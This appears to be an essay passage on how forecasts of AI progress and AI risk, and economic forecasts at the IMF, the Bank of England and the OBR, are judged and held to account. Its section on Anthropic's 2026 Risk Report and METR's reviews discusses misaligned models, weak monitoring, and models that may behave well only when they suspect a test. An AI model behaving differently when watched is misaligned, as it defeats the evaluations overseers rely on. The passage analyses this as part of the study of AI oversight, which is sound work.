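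### The argument that governments should ignore the numbers

Two Princeton computer scientists, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, set out the main objection in a 2024 essay, *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. The essay starts from the premise that a government must justify its restrictions with reasons that the people restricted could reasonably accept. An official's hunch is therefore not enough to forbid a company to release a model or a researcher to study one.

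Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a probability can be justified in three ways, none of which works for human extinction caused by AI. They conclude that such estimates are guesses, however precise they look. The first way is to count similar past events, as an insurer does with house fires. But AI has never driven a species like ours extinct, and there is no agreement on which past events are similar enough to count. The second is to use a well-tested theory, as astronomers do when they calculate an asteroid's path, but no such theory covers AI and extinction. The third is to rely on people with a record of good judgement. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that a record on elections and oil prices doesn't carry over to rare and unprecedented disasters, and that there are too few such disasters for anyone to build a record on them.

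They add that the guesses are probably too high, because people who worry about AI are more likely to study the risk and to answer questions about it. Since extinction is so bad, a small error in the guess can reverse a decision. They want governments to choose policies that make sense across a wide range of estimates, including a negligible one.

The follow-up supports the premise about judgement, since forecasters' accuracy on near-term questions did not show who was right about extinction. The premise about past events is less secure, because forecasters can use looser comparisons, such as the fate of less capable species that met more capable ones, and argue over how far they apply. They would still know much less than an insurer does.

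The usual reply is that policy decisions rely on some estimate of the risk, whether or not anyone writes it down. As an invented example, suppose a safety rule would cost the United States $50 billion and remove a tenth of the risk of extinction. If we count only the 340 million Americans now alive and value each life at $10 million, the rule is worth its cost when the risk is above about 0.015%. The superforecasters' 0.38% and the experts' 3% are well above that threshold, while Fodor's 0.0005% is below it. An official who refuses to discuss probabilities and rejects the rule is acting as if the risk were below 0.015%, or as if the rule wouldn't work, without having to defend either belief.

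This calculation also illustrates Narayanan and Kapoor's worry that, with stakes this large, almost any guess above zero will justify almost any rule, including one that makes things worse. The "tenth of the risk" is as much a guess as the risk itself. If the rule instead raised the risk by a tenth, perhaps by concentrating AI in a few hands, the same calculation would count just as strongly against it.

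Replacing the number with a phrase makes the guess harder to see but does not remove it. In 1951 American intelligence analysts wrote that a Soviet attack on Yugoslavia was a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, one of the officials responsible, had meant odds of about 65%. When he asked the colleagues who had agreed on the wording what odds they had meant, their answers ranged from 20% to 80%. Choosing a number would have exposed that disagreement before the report went out.

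Narayanan and Kapoor have a good case against a government calculating its policy from the 3% as if it were a measurement, but a weaker case against publishing the figure, provided that people can see how uncertain it is. The tournament's results also give some support to the kind of policy Narayanan and Kapoor prefer. When asked how to divide an extra $10,000 among efforts to prevent catastrophes, superforecasters and experts both gave the largest share to AI, although their estimates of the chance of extinction differed by a factor of eight.

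### How Anthropic rated its own risk

AI companies also publish estimates of the danger from their own models, mostly in words rather than numbers. In August 2026 Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models, which pursue aims their developers didn't intend, as low. This was up from "very low" in its previous rating, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post for security specialists.

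Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) bases this conclusion on three claims. The models are unlikely to have strong abilities they could hide. They are unlikely to be badly misaligned without Anthropic knowing. If they were, the company's monitoring and other precautions would probably, or at least quite possibly, prevent a catastrophe.

In the second of these claims, the report rates severe, pervasive and unknown misalignment as "very unlikely". It gives four lines of evidence, each of which makes such misalignment only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". Several weak pieces of evidence can add up to a strong one if they are independent. But Anthropic lists among the report's limitations that models may recognize tests more often than the company believes. A model that behaves well whenever it suspects a test could undermine more than one line of evidence at once, which would make the combined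 evidence much weaker. If the report had used numbers, readers could have seen how much independence the argument assumed.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's verdict in October in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, mainly because the models weren't yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They put much less weight on Anthropic's safeguards or on its success in training the models to behave. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk.

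An inspector might agree with a dam's owner that the dam is safe this year, but on the grounds that the reservoir is half empty. The owner is right, but anyone relying on that conclusion needs to know the reason, because the reservoir is filling. If Anthropic's models are safe mainly because of what they can't do, a "low" risk rating will stop being valid as they improve, and they are improving quickly. The rating would have stayed valid longer if it had rested on good alignment. A risk estimate can be correct but poorly grounded, and this flaw can go unnoticed until it is too late for the discovery to help. If the method would have produced "low" whether or not the models were well aligned, readers learned little from the rating that they couldn't have worked out from the models' limits.

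The review was limited because Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic had the right to veto publication or redact any part. It did neither, and prompted only minor changes. The internal version contained examples that the public one left out, and these led the reviewers to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

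In November METR examined a different danger, that AI would speed up AI research beyond anyone's control, and this time it had much more access. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the risk from the models of mid-July was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR discloses in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. This is a reasonable concern, since faster rivals are part of the danger, but it means the public now has to rely on METR's judgment instead of Anthropic's.

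Some people think that trust is misplaced. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR is too small and too close to the company, and that Anthropic can withdraw whatever authority METR has. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works in a building that hosts some of them. Even so, METR does not approve whatever Anthropic gives it. Its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) accepted the report's conclusion but disputed part of the argument, and in May 2026 METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support a "very low" rating for automated research. But Anthropic was not obliged to ask for these reviews, and because it can stop using METR, METR has a reason to be lenient. Readers can't measure how much this affects its reviews.

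### What authors owe when outcomes cannot check them

Because nobody can hold these forecasters accountable for how their forecasts turn out, they have to meet most of their obligations when they publish. The first is to define the outcome. Amodei's 25% covers an outcome described so loosely that two people could agree on the number and disagree about whether the outcome had happened. The tournament's definition, fewer than 5,000 people alive by 2100, is clear.

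Forecasters should also give their reasoning in enough detail that a critic can change one part and see what happens to the rest, as Carlsmith's readers can. A range helps if it comes from making such changes. If a forecaster says "between 6% and 25%, depending on these four judgements", readers know what to argue about. A bare "10% to 20%" may mean only that the forecaster is unsure, and he should say whether it is his own view or a blend of his and other people's.

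The reasoning behind such a forecast usually includes predictions about the near future, and a forecaster can say which events would change her estimate. The superforecasters could have written in 2022 that an AI winning a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 would make them raise their estimates of extinction, and by how much. A forecaster who has said this should publish a new estimate when the event happens.

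When the evidence has to stay secret, readers must rely on outside review. Such review can replace openness only if the reviewers see the evidence itself, can publish an unfavourable verdict without permission, and can tell readers what the company withheld. Anthropic's October review met only the third condition. In November the reviewers did see the evidence, and readers at least learned how much was missing.

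## Forecasts that expected too little of AI

Respected judges underestimated AI long before 2022, when superforecasters gave it a 2.3% chance of Olympiad gold by 2025. James Lighthill did so in a 1973 report for the body that funded British science, reacting to forecasts that had been far too optimistic.

### Simon, Minsky and Lighthill

In 1957 Herbert Simon predicted that within ten years a computer would be the world chess champion and discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem. In 1967 Marvin Minsky, a co-founder of MIT's AI laboratory, predicted that people would substantially solve the problem of creating artificial intelligence within a generation. *The Lighthill Report*, an online history, records both predictions and presents their failure as what gave Lighthill his opening. Simon's chess prediction came true in 1997, thirty years late, when IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry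 Kasparov.

Brian Flowers, the head of the Science Research Council, asked Lighthill, a Cambridge mathematician famous for his work on fluids, to review AI. Lighthill (1973) explained in *Artificial Intelligence* that the Council was receiving more and more applications to fund AI research at the time. He said he was giving a lay person's view after two months of reading and discussion. The AI pioneer John McCarthy noted in *Review of “Artificial Intelligence”* that Lighthill listed many authors but no specific papers.

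Lighthill thought computers had been useful in factory automation and in the study of the brain, according to the Royal Society's *Brain boxes* (2025). He saw little value in research on AI for its own sake, much of which aimed at general-purpose robots. One of his main technical reasons was the "combinatorial explosion". If a program looking for a proof has ten possible moves at each step, a 20-step proof is one of 10²⁰ sequences, and a computer a thousand times faster can search only three steps deeper. Lighthill wrote that in theorem proving the explosion was "rapidly cancelling out any advantages from increase in computer power".

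Lighthill was right about programs that search blindly, and researchers took decades to do much better. In 1986 he told a magazine that AI had developed "very much as I forecast", which was reasonable then. But a program can learn which moves are worth trying. If it can narrow ten moves to two at each of 20 steps, the 10²⁰ possible sequences shrink to about a million. Lighthill also praised a program by Terry Winograd that followed typed English instructions about toy blocks, but added that "One swallow does not make a summer". AI later made its breakthrough with the public through conversation in ordinary English.

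The historian Agar (2020), in *What is science for?*, traces Lighthill's criticisms to his lifelong belief that the best research stays close to practical problems. His low opinion of AI therefore rested partly on a view about science in general. Agar also found that the Council had guided Lighthill before he wrote his report, although Lighthill called it independent. This lack of candour was a worse fault than his inexperience in AI, which he admitted.

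British AI research slowed sharply after the report, and many writers have blamed Lighthill for this "AI winter". The Council's steer suggests it was already leaning towards his conclusion. The sociologist James Fleck noted that AI researchers at Edinburgh, the main British centre, had made enemies in other departments by attracting so much talent and publicity while doing little teaching. Lighthill claimed in 1982 that the reorganisation after his report had helped AI at Edinburgh to flourish. That year the computer scientist Roger Needham, who had basically agreed with Lighthill in 1973, co-wrote a review that recommended significantly upgrading Edinburgh's staff and facilities.

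Lighthill probably didn't cause the cuts alone. The Council was already inclined to make them, and the reasons he gave, backed by his reputation, made the decision easier to defend. An expert who knows which answer his client hopes for has more reason to check his own answer, because the client won't check it.

### Why AI researchers' dates were too late

Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts explains in its *FAQ* that she has run the largest series of surveys of AI researchers, with rounds in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. In *Through a Glass Darkly*, the blogger Alexander, who later rewrote *AI 2027*, compared the first two rounds with what had happened. In 2016, 352 researchers gave dates for 32 milestones, such as writing a high-school history essay. By his grading, they were too early on six, too late on six, and exactly right on the essay (2023).

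In the 2022 round, nine milestones arrived earlier than the researchers expected and none arrived later. The researchers had given eight of the nine less than a 10% chance of arriving so early. Some had already happened when the researchers answered. For example, an AI had beaten poker champions in 2019, but the researchers expected this in 2027. ChatGPT came out three months after the survey ended, and Alexander's judges ruled that it met five milestones that the researchers had expected to take four to ten years.

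Alexander suspects that respondents pick a number of years that sounds reasonable instead of estimating a date. If a researcher says "about six years" whenever a problem seems hard but possible, she will look prescient in 2016 about something that arrives in 2022, and foolish if she gives the same answer in 2022. The evidence partly fits this explanation, because the typical forecast date moved three years later over the six years between the surveys. It should not have moved unless researchers had learned something new.

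Todd reports that in the December 2024 round, the median forecast of over 1,000 researchers was that AI would solve a mathematical problem of Millennium Prize difficulty in about 2054. The Millennium Prize Problems are seven questions for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million each. AI solved one, about the equations of fluid flow, in September 2026. In November a mathematician at Anthropic, working with the company's model Claude, proved another, the Riemann hypothesis.

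A median of 2054 does not rule out 2026. Suppose for simplicity that a researcher thought the chance was the same every year. Her 50% chance over thirty years then implies a chance over the first 21 months of

$$1-0.5^{1.75/30}\approx 0.04$$

One surprise of that size would mean little, but these researchers' colleagues had already been surprised eight times in the 2022 round, always in the same direction. Anyone who knew that record when answering in 2024 had a reason to give earlier dates.

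LEAP, the panel that Todd joined, did somewhat better. According to *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, the Forecasting Research Institute built it from more than 330 computer scientists, industry experts, economists and policy specialists, plus 60 superforecasters. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) records that the median expert gave AI a 10% chance of solving a Millennium problem, or substantially helping to, by 2027 and a 60% chance by 2040. Sarma and colleagues point out that a quarter of the experts put the chance by 2040 at 81%, while another quarter put it at 30%. A government that heard only the median would not have known that some of the panel thought success by 2030 more likely than not.

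Even in June 2026, the median forecast for *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem?* (2024), a question on the forecasting site Metaculus, was December 2035, though only 17 people had answered. The question also sets a harder test, because the AI must work independently and a peer-reviewed journal must publish the proof, so the September result did not settle it when it appeared. Some of the 17 may have been allowing for slow journal publication.

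### Todd's comparison and the survey on 2025

In October 2026 Todd compared four groups' forecasts of AI progress over the previous 18 months. He concluded that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress most, that AI experts had done better but still expected it to be too slow, and that company leaders had expected it to be slightly too fast. He wrote that developments the leaders predicted within six months tended to take six to eighteen months.

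Several measures besides FrontierMath, the mathematics test on which Todd's own forecast was far too low, support his view. Most forecasters expected AI to complete three-hour software tasks with 80% reliability by the end of 2026, and it did so in April. The superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by December, but it was already $100 billion in July. On LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, Todd's forecast for the end of 2026 was 23%, well above the average forecast, but the score reached 53% a year early.

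The comparison is limited because it uses only a few measures, mostly test scores and revenue, and AI did very well on both. Todd chose the measures and was one of the forecasters. The result also favors him because many people had accused him of believing company hype when he argued in March 2025 that AGI by 2030 was a serious possibility, though he reports his own misses in detail. Company leaders weren't answering fixed questions, so their grade depends on which remarks the grader counts. Including Musk's dates for self-driving cars would lower it a good deal. "Slightly too fast" is also a generous description, since something predicted to take six months that takes eighteen has taken three times as long. Todd adds that most forecasters, including him, rightly expected no large effects on economic growth or employment by now.

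A survey by the AI Digest, a website that explains AI to the public, asked 421 people for forecasts of AI at the end of 2025. Epoch AI, a research group, graded the answers in a post written with the AI Digest and the AI Futures Project. The errors went both ways:

| Measure at the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% |
| RE-Bench (machine learning research; human expert = 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
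| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software bugs) | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (hacking) | 62% | 82% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | 2% | 0.6% |

These respondents were unusual in how capable they expected AI to become. Half of them expected machines to outdo human workers at every task by 2030, and three-quarters saw more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to something as bad as human extinction. Even they underestimated AI companies' revenue by almost half. Respondents who expected human-level AI later than 2030 forecast the next year's test results about as well as those who expected it sooner.

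The FrontierMath row makes the LEAP panel's forecasts harder to excuse. The survey's respondents had forecast 40% for the end of 2025. LEAP's experts answered months later, when AI was already better, yet most of them forecast less than 32% for the end of 2026. The public evidence supported a higher forecast.

### Gary Marcus

Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University, is probably the best-known sceptic about current AI, and his record is better than his critics allow. Marcus (2025), in *The most underreported and important story in AI right now*, argued that "pure scaling" had failed to produce AGI, despite investment of about half a trillion dollars. Pure scaling means making models bigger and training them on more data, without changing the method. In *‘Not on the Best Path’*, an interview with Hoffmann, he said that large language models had reached a "point of diminishing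 returns". *Generative AI's most prominent sceptic doubles down*, a profile in The Star (May 2025), describes his view that generative AI is too flawed to transform the world.

The claim about pure scaling holds up fairly well if taken literally. Todd credits recent progress to bigger training runs, but also to training by trial and error, letting models reason for longer, and software that lets them act as agents, which are not pure scaling. But someone who heard in 2025 that scaling had failed and returns were diminishing would have expected AI to improve slowly, and that was badly wrong.

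Marcus's reply to Eric Schmidt is harder to defend. In July 2025 he called Schmidt's forecast on mathematics "pure fantasy", which gave it no chance of coming true. Many careful people would have thought Schmidt too confident. Todd gave AI only a 7% chance of solving a Millennium problem by the end of 2027, and calls that estimate "woefully off". If Marcus had said one in ten, he would have matched the median LEAP expert, and his readers would have known that Schmidt might be right.

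Marcus has also been right when enthusiasts were wrong. His *Nobel Prizes and The AI Hype Hall of Fame* lists Hinton's forecast about radiologists first, followed by Musk's 2019 promise of robotaxis within a year. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointed people when it launched in August 2025, after a long build-up that Marcus had mocked. Marcus, the most prominent low forecaster, also wanted more regulation, although people often assume that low forecasts lead to less. In 2023 he sat beside Sam Altman at a Senate hearing and urged politicians to consider regulation, and he kept criticising the companies after Altman had stopped calling for caution.

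### Forecasters who admitted being too slow

Ajeya Cotra, who came third in the AI Digest survey and now works at METR, published new forecasts on 14 January 2026. The best model could then do software tasks of about five hours with 50% reliability, and she forecast 24 hours for the end of the year. In February Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours, although METR's margin of error ran from 5 to 66 hours. Within weeks of publishing, Cotra thought her software forecasts "much too conservative", and she explained why in Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026).

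Her error lay in the choice of trend. Over 2019–2025 the length of task had doubled about every seven months, but during 2025 it doubled about every three and a half. Twelve more months at each rate would give

$$5\times2^{12/7}\approx 16\ \text{hours}\qquad\text{or}\qquad 5\times2^{12/3.5}\approx 54\ \text{hours}$$

She had picked a number near the lower one because she was used to a rule of thumb of two doublings a year. She revised her estimate to say that AI would pass 100 hours by December. Todd made much the same mistake in 2025. Readers can learn from admissions like these because the forecasters identify the faulty step and replace it.

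The forecaster Robert de Neufville withdrew a different kind of claim in *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026). In 2025 he had written that the best language models couldn't compete with the best human forecasters on social and political questions, and he had doubted that language models were the right tool for the job. He still thinks the first claim was probably true then, but in August 2026 he judged the models close to human performance. AI agents held five of the top ten places in a Metaculus tournament that month. He also disclosed that he works with an AI forecasting company, so he now has an interest in AI forecasters being judged favorably.

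Many others revised their forecasts in November, after METR's report on the pace of research at Anthropic. According to Mowshowitz, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030. Mowshowitz wrote that people "should have made a lot of these updates months ago", since the companies had been describing the same acceleration all along. That is a little harsh, because an outside measurement is better evidence than a company's word about itself. But it is fair criticism of people who dismissed the companies' statements without checking them and then said that surprising news had changed their minds.

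### Who relied on the low forecasts

Officials are the people most likely to have acted on forecasts that were too slow. By Ursula von der Leyen's account, when the EU negotiated its current budget it expected AI to approach human reasoning only around 2050. This is direct evidence that a slow forecast reached officials, but it doesn't show what the EU would have paid for if it had expected AI sooner, so nobody can say how much harm the forecast did.

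American officials used slow forecasts more openly as an argument. In August 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, said that predictions of a rapid take-off to superintelligence had been wrong, while his administration was trying to discourage states from regulating AI. He had other reasons to oppose state laws, including competition with China, and would probably have opposed them whatever the forecasters said. He could quote the forecasts in support of his position, but there is only weak evidence that they changed any decision.

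Low forecasts of danger could do more harm. The AI Digest's respondents gave a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of its models' risks involving chemical, biological and similar weapons from "medium" to "high" during 2025, and it did. Many of them hadn't expected models to give people without expert training meaningful help in making such weapons. A health agency that relied on this forecast might now be underprepared, but there is no sign that any did.

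In October 2025 Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, said in an interview that AGI was at least a decade away. According to Fortune (2025), the head of a prediction-market company wrote that if the interview didn't pop the AI bubble, nothing would. Investors seem to have paid little attention and kept putting money into AI.

Mathematicians have the strongest grounds for complaint about these forecasts. *Early Career Researcher Responses to AI in Math* (Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff, 2026) reports a survey of 268 graduate students and postdocs at almost 60 institutions. About 70% said their chance of staying in academic mathematics had fallen over the previous couple of months. Almost all answered before 6 October, when OpenAI released hundreds of AI-generated results, so the figure might well be higher now.

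Someone who began a mathematics doctorate in 2022 could have read Grace's survey of that year, in which the median date for AI proving theorems fit for a top journal was 2037, and reasonably concluded that she had fifteen years to establish herself. But the survey of mathematicians asked how they feel about AI now, not whether they had consulted a forecast when choosing their careers, and most people choose mathematics because they love it. The students who avoided radiology told researchers that fear of AI had influenced them. Nobody has comparable evidence that the 2037 date reassured mathematicians, so the harm is plausible but so far unproven.

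### Why few people call a dismissal irresponsible

Lighthill's targets called his report irresponsible, or something close to it. Eleven American researchers wrote jointly to Flowers in protest, and Donald Michie, who led the machine intelligence work at Edinburgh, was still complaining in the 1980s that Lighthill had been unqualified and hasty. These researchers knew what they stood to lose, just as a customer who paid Tesla $3,000 for a feature that never came knows what was lost and can prove it. Most people harmed by a modern dismissal of AI don't know it, because their loss is a precaution that somebody else never took or a career change that they never considered.

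Sceptics also have a good general argument. In *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, the philosopher Dan Williams (2026), who is himself sceptical about imminent superintelligence, starts from the principle that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence. Crazy things rarely happen, and someone who had doubted every bold forecast about AI from Simon's onwards would have been right for decades. People therefore expect anyone who predicts a great change to prove it, and regard doubters as prudent. A bold forecast also usually comes with a call for expensive action, whereas a dismissal seems to require none.

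This argument justifies giving a bold forecast a low probability, but not treating it as impossible, and the difference can change what people should do. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a government can spend €1 billion on preparations that will save €20 billion if very capable AI arrives within five years. The spending is worthwhile if the chance is above 5%. An adviser who thinks the chance is 10% but calls the idea a fantasy leads the government to the wrong choice, as does one who thinks it is 1% but announces 50%. The harm that each kind of mistake would do, which philosophers call inductive risk, matters as much when an adviser dismisses very capable AI as when they predict it soon, because advice to carry on as usual also affects what people do.

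Williams holds sceptics to a standard that seems about right. They should not deny what AI can already do or confidently predict that progress is about to stop. They must also accept that the people they doubt may be right, and that this possibility should "weigh heavily on collective decision making". He thinks the best sceptical arguments show at most that enthusiasts are wrong about the speed and scale of change, not its direction. By this standard, a LEAP expert who gave a 10% chance to a Millennium proof by 2027 was a responsible sceptic who turned out to be wrong.

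Treating sceptics more leniently was fairer in 2016 than it is today. The researchers surveyed that year had erred about equally in both directions, so sceptics had no particular reason to think they were underestimating AI. By 2024 anyone who followed the subject could see that nearly all the recent errors about what AI could do had been underestimates. Sceptics who kept giving the same distant dates without explaining why the earlier ones had been wrong were making the same mistake as Musk, in the opposite direction.

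## How economic forecasters answer for their errors

Most of the recent forecasts of what AI can do were too low, but only a few dozen can be checked. Economists have forecast growth for many countries every year for decades, so researchers can count their mistakes.

### Recessions that nobody expected

An, Jalles and Loungani (2018) compared forecasts with results for 63 countries from 1992 to 2014 in *How Well Do Economists Forecast Recessions?*, an International Monetary Fund (IMF) working paper. They counted 153 recessions, defined as calendar years in which a country's output fell. The table gives the number that forecasters expected.

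| Date of forecast | Private forecasters (average) | IMF |
|---|---|---|
| April of the year before | 5 | 6 |
| October of the year before | 14 | 17 |
| April of the recession year | 84 | 81 |
| October of the recession year | 118 | 113 |

Private forecasters missed 148 of 153 recessions in their forecasts from April of the year before, and raised false alarms in only eight of the 1,153 country-years without a recession. They were therefore wrong 156 times about whether output would fall, three more times than someone who never predicted a recession would have been.

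A forecast of 1% growth is a central estimate, so it leaves room for a recession. But in the April before a recession year, the forecasters overestimated growth by nearly six percentage points on average.

An and colleagues suggest several possible reasons why forecasters miss recessions. Forecasters may lack the information, because data arrive late and models rarely produce big swings. They may also lack the incentive, since an economist who wrongly predicts a recession may lose more reputation than she would gain by being right. Forecasters missed booms too, which An and colleagues take as some evidence that information is the problem. That inference seems a little hasty, because being the only person to predict a boom also takes nerve.

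Another possible reason is habit. The economist William Nordhaus argued in 1987 that people absorb news too slowly. This can be tested, because if a forecast already uses everything its author knows, nobody should be able to predict which way she will revise it next. But when private forecasters cut a growth forecast by one point between October and April, they typically cut it by about a third of a point more by the following October.

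Economists have also made the opposite mistake, predicting a recession that never came. In October 2022, Bloomberg Economics put the chance of an American recession at 100%, according to Axios' *Why everyone was so wrong about the 2023 economy* (2023). Daniel's *Economists were mostly dead wrong about America crashing into recession* (2023) reports that 70% of economists polled that December expected one, and 58% still did the following July. A reader of the statistics blog post *Whassup with those economists who predicted a recession that then didn't happen?* (2024) noticed that one forecaster had called the recession "baked in the cake" and later explained that it had always been less than certain. Forecasters who have doubts should publish them with the forecast.

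### The Bank of England's inflation error

In mid-2021 the Bank of England expected inflation of about 3% in late 2022, but it reached 11.1%. A worker who had accepted a 3% pay rise because of that forecast could buy about 7% less with her wages than a year earlier.

In July 2023 the Bank of England's governing body asked Ben Bernanke, who had led the US Federal Reserve through the 2008 financial crisis, to review its forecasting. That November a House of Lords committee complained that the Bank had relied too much on "inadequate forecasting models", according to the Jersey Evening Post. In *Forecasting for monetary policy making and communication at the Bank of England*, Bernanke (2024) called the Bank's difficulties "hardly unique" and found that other central banks' forecasts had got worse by a similar amount. But he sharply criticised the Bank's outdated software and wanted its staff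 to identify and explain large errors regularly. He also wanted the Bank to publish alternative scenarios and drop its fan charts, which show a spread of probabilities around the most likely path and "receive little attention from the public", as quoted in MNI's *Bernanke Review Tells BOE To Shift To Scenario Analysis*. The Bank of England (2024) accepted all twelve of his recommendations.

The Bank of England published its first regular account of its forecast errors, the *Forecast Evaluation Report* (2026), in January 2026. The report examines how large the errors were, whether they were biased in one direction, and whether the forecasters made good use of what they knew at the time. It found that neither outside economists nor several statistical models had forecast better than the Bank over the past decade. *Forecasting for monetary policy* (2025), a separate evaluation, also found the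 Bank's inflation forecasts accurate by common benchmarks, despite the large recent errors. The 2026 report did find bias in some of the Bank's forecasts, which had overestimated unemployment since 2015 and repeatedly underestimated medium-term inflation after 2022.

To find out why the 2021 forecast was so wrong, Bank staff reran the models behind it with actual energy prices. Energy explained about half of the error. Russia's invasion of Ukraine had driven up those prices, and it is hard to blame forecasters for not expecting it in 2021. In the speech *Central reservations*, Taylor (2026), a member of the committee that sets interest rates, compares judging the Bank on such events to grading this week's homework with last week's answers.

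Other global factors explained most of the rest, but these excuse the Bank less. Part of that share is the effect that higher export prices around the world should have had according to the Bank's models. Another part, which the staff estimated afterwards, is the additional effect that those prices turned out to have. Rising export prices may have been bad luck, but underestimating what they would do to British inflation was a fault in the models. (It may well have been a fault that nobody could have spotted in 2021.)

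Taylor also describes a more awkward fault in the Bank's forecasts, which assume that interest rates will follow the path implied by financial markets. In recent years that path was higher than most people expected, and rates that high would have pushed forecast inflation below the 2% target. To bring it back to target, the forecasts in effect assumed a recovery in spending that repeatedly did not happen, and from February 2025 to February 2026 the errors were all in the same direction. He adds that the committee had often used its published inflation forecast to hint at where interest rates should go, which sometimes meant adjusting the forecast substantially.

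The committee used to call its forecast its "best collective judgement". If its members sometimes adjusted the forecast to send a message, that description was not quite candid, even though the financial markets probably understood. The Bank now describes its main forecast more modestly, as a baseline that a majority of the committee finds reasonable. Company heads who forecast AGI while raising money are also sending a message along with the date.

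In April 2026, with war in the Middle East driving energy prices, the Bank of England published three scenarios and no central forecast. Taylor objected that scenarios don't show which outcome is most likely, and he defended the fan chart because it at least displayed uncertainty. By November the Bank had restored the central forecast, alongside two scenarios, and its *Monetary Policy Report* (2026) put inflation at around 5% by the middle of 2027. That forecast will be a fair test of what the Bank learned from 2022.

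### A forecaster that the law obliges to grade itself

The Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR) has produced the British government's official forecasts since 2010, and an Act of Parliament requires it to assess their accuracy at least once a year. In its *Forecast evaluation report* (2026), the OBR tries to separate shocks and later changes in government policy from things it could have anticipated and from plain mistakes.

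In March 2024 the OBR forecast government borrowing of £87 billion for the financial year 2024–25. The government borrowed £152 billion. Tax receipts came in almost exactly as forecast, so nearly all of the £65 billion gap came from spending. Inflation and interest rates stayed higher than expected, and that autumn's budget raised departmental spending substantially. The OBR has to assume that the government will keep to its stated policy, so it would be unfair to blame it for the budget. Readers should still know that the assumption usually fails, and the OBR says so in its foreword.

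The OBR's July 2020 scenario put borrowing for the same year at £116 billion, which was only £36 billion too low because two much larger errors nearly cancelled out. Nobody had foreseen the inflation, so spending was £216 billion higher than in the scenario and receipts were £180 billion higher. Someone who checked only the borrowing figure would have wrongly concluded that the OBR forecast more accurately five years ahead than one year ahead.

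The OBR's forecasts are also biased. Its 2025 evaluation, as quoted by MNI, found that it had underestimated growth one year ahead by 0.4 percentage points on average and overestimated it further ahead, and that other British forecasters had the same biases. Overestimating growth in later years matters because governments base long-term plans on the revenue they expect from it. The OBR's *Forecast evaluation report* (2023) had already described a tendency to overestimate growth and underestimate borrowing, so acknowledging a bias does not seem to be enough to correct it. Elon Musk also admitted that his predicted dates tended to be too early and kept giving early dates, though Tesla never had to publish a yearly count of the ones he missed.

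### Forecasts that change what they forecast

Some forecasts fail because people believe them. Economists worried for a long time that this made correct public forecasts impossible in principle, until Grunberg and Modigliani (1954), in *The Predictability of Social Events*, showed that it need not. Write $f$ for the published forecast and $g(f)$ for the outcome after people have reacted to it. A correct public forecast is one where

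$$g(f)=f$$

Suppose, with invented numbers, that wheat sold for €240 a tonne last year. Farmers plant more when they expect a high price, and a bigger harvest lowers the price, so if they expect a price of $f$, the actual price will be $g(f)=300-0.5f$. Without a forecast, farmers expect last year's €240, and the price falls to €180. An economist who predicts €180 will be right if she keeps her forecast private. If she publishes it, farmers plant less and the price is €210. A published forecast of €200 would be accurate, because 300 − 0.5 × 200 = 200.

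That works only if the farmers believe her completely. If they expect a price halfway between her forecast and last year's, the correct forecast becomes €192. Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, points out that the forecaster therefore has to know how much people will believe her, and may never find the correct forecast even though it exists.

Grunberg and Modigliani proved that a correct public forecast exists if the outcome $g(f)$ that follows a forecast $f$ is continuous and bounded, meaning that a small change in the forecast never makes the outcome jump and the outcome stays within a fixed range. Suppose the forecast is a probability. At $f=0$ the true chance $g(f)$ can't be below the forecast, and at $f=1$ it can't be above it. If $g$ is continuous, the two must therefore be equal for some $f$ from 0 to 1.

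Governments often change policy abruptly when a forecast crosses a threshold. Suppose an epidemic has an 80% chance of spreading if the government does nothing and a 10% chance if it closes the borders, and the government closes them whenever the forecast is 50% or more. If the forecast is below 50%, the borders stay open and the true chance is 80%. If it is 50% or more, the borders close and the true chance is 10%. No single number is therefore correct, but the forecaster can still tell the truth by giving both probabilities and the policy each depends on.

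A public forecast that a bank will fail can cause the failure. Banks lend out most of their deposits and can't repay everybody at once. Suppose a bank has a 1% chance of failing this month if its customers stay calm and a 99% chance if they rush to withdraw. If they will rush when they read that failure is likely, 1% and 99% would both be correct forecasts to publish. An analyst who publishes 99% will almost certainly turn out to be right, but she will have ruined the bank. Her accuracy is no defence, although it would be different if the bank had already been insolvent. Critics who fear that *AI 2027* will feed a race with China are worried about this kind of self-fulfilling forecast.

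If an economist warns of a recession and the central bank heeds her warning and prevents it, her forecast proves false because it did some good, and blaming her for that would be perverse. A writer on the economics site Econlib makes the related point that if the Federal Reserve could have predicted a recession, it would have prevented it.
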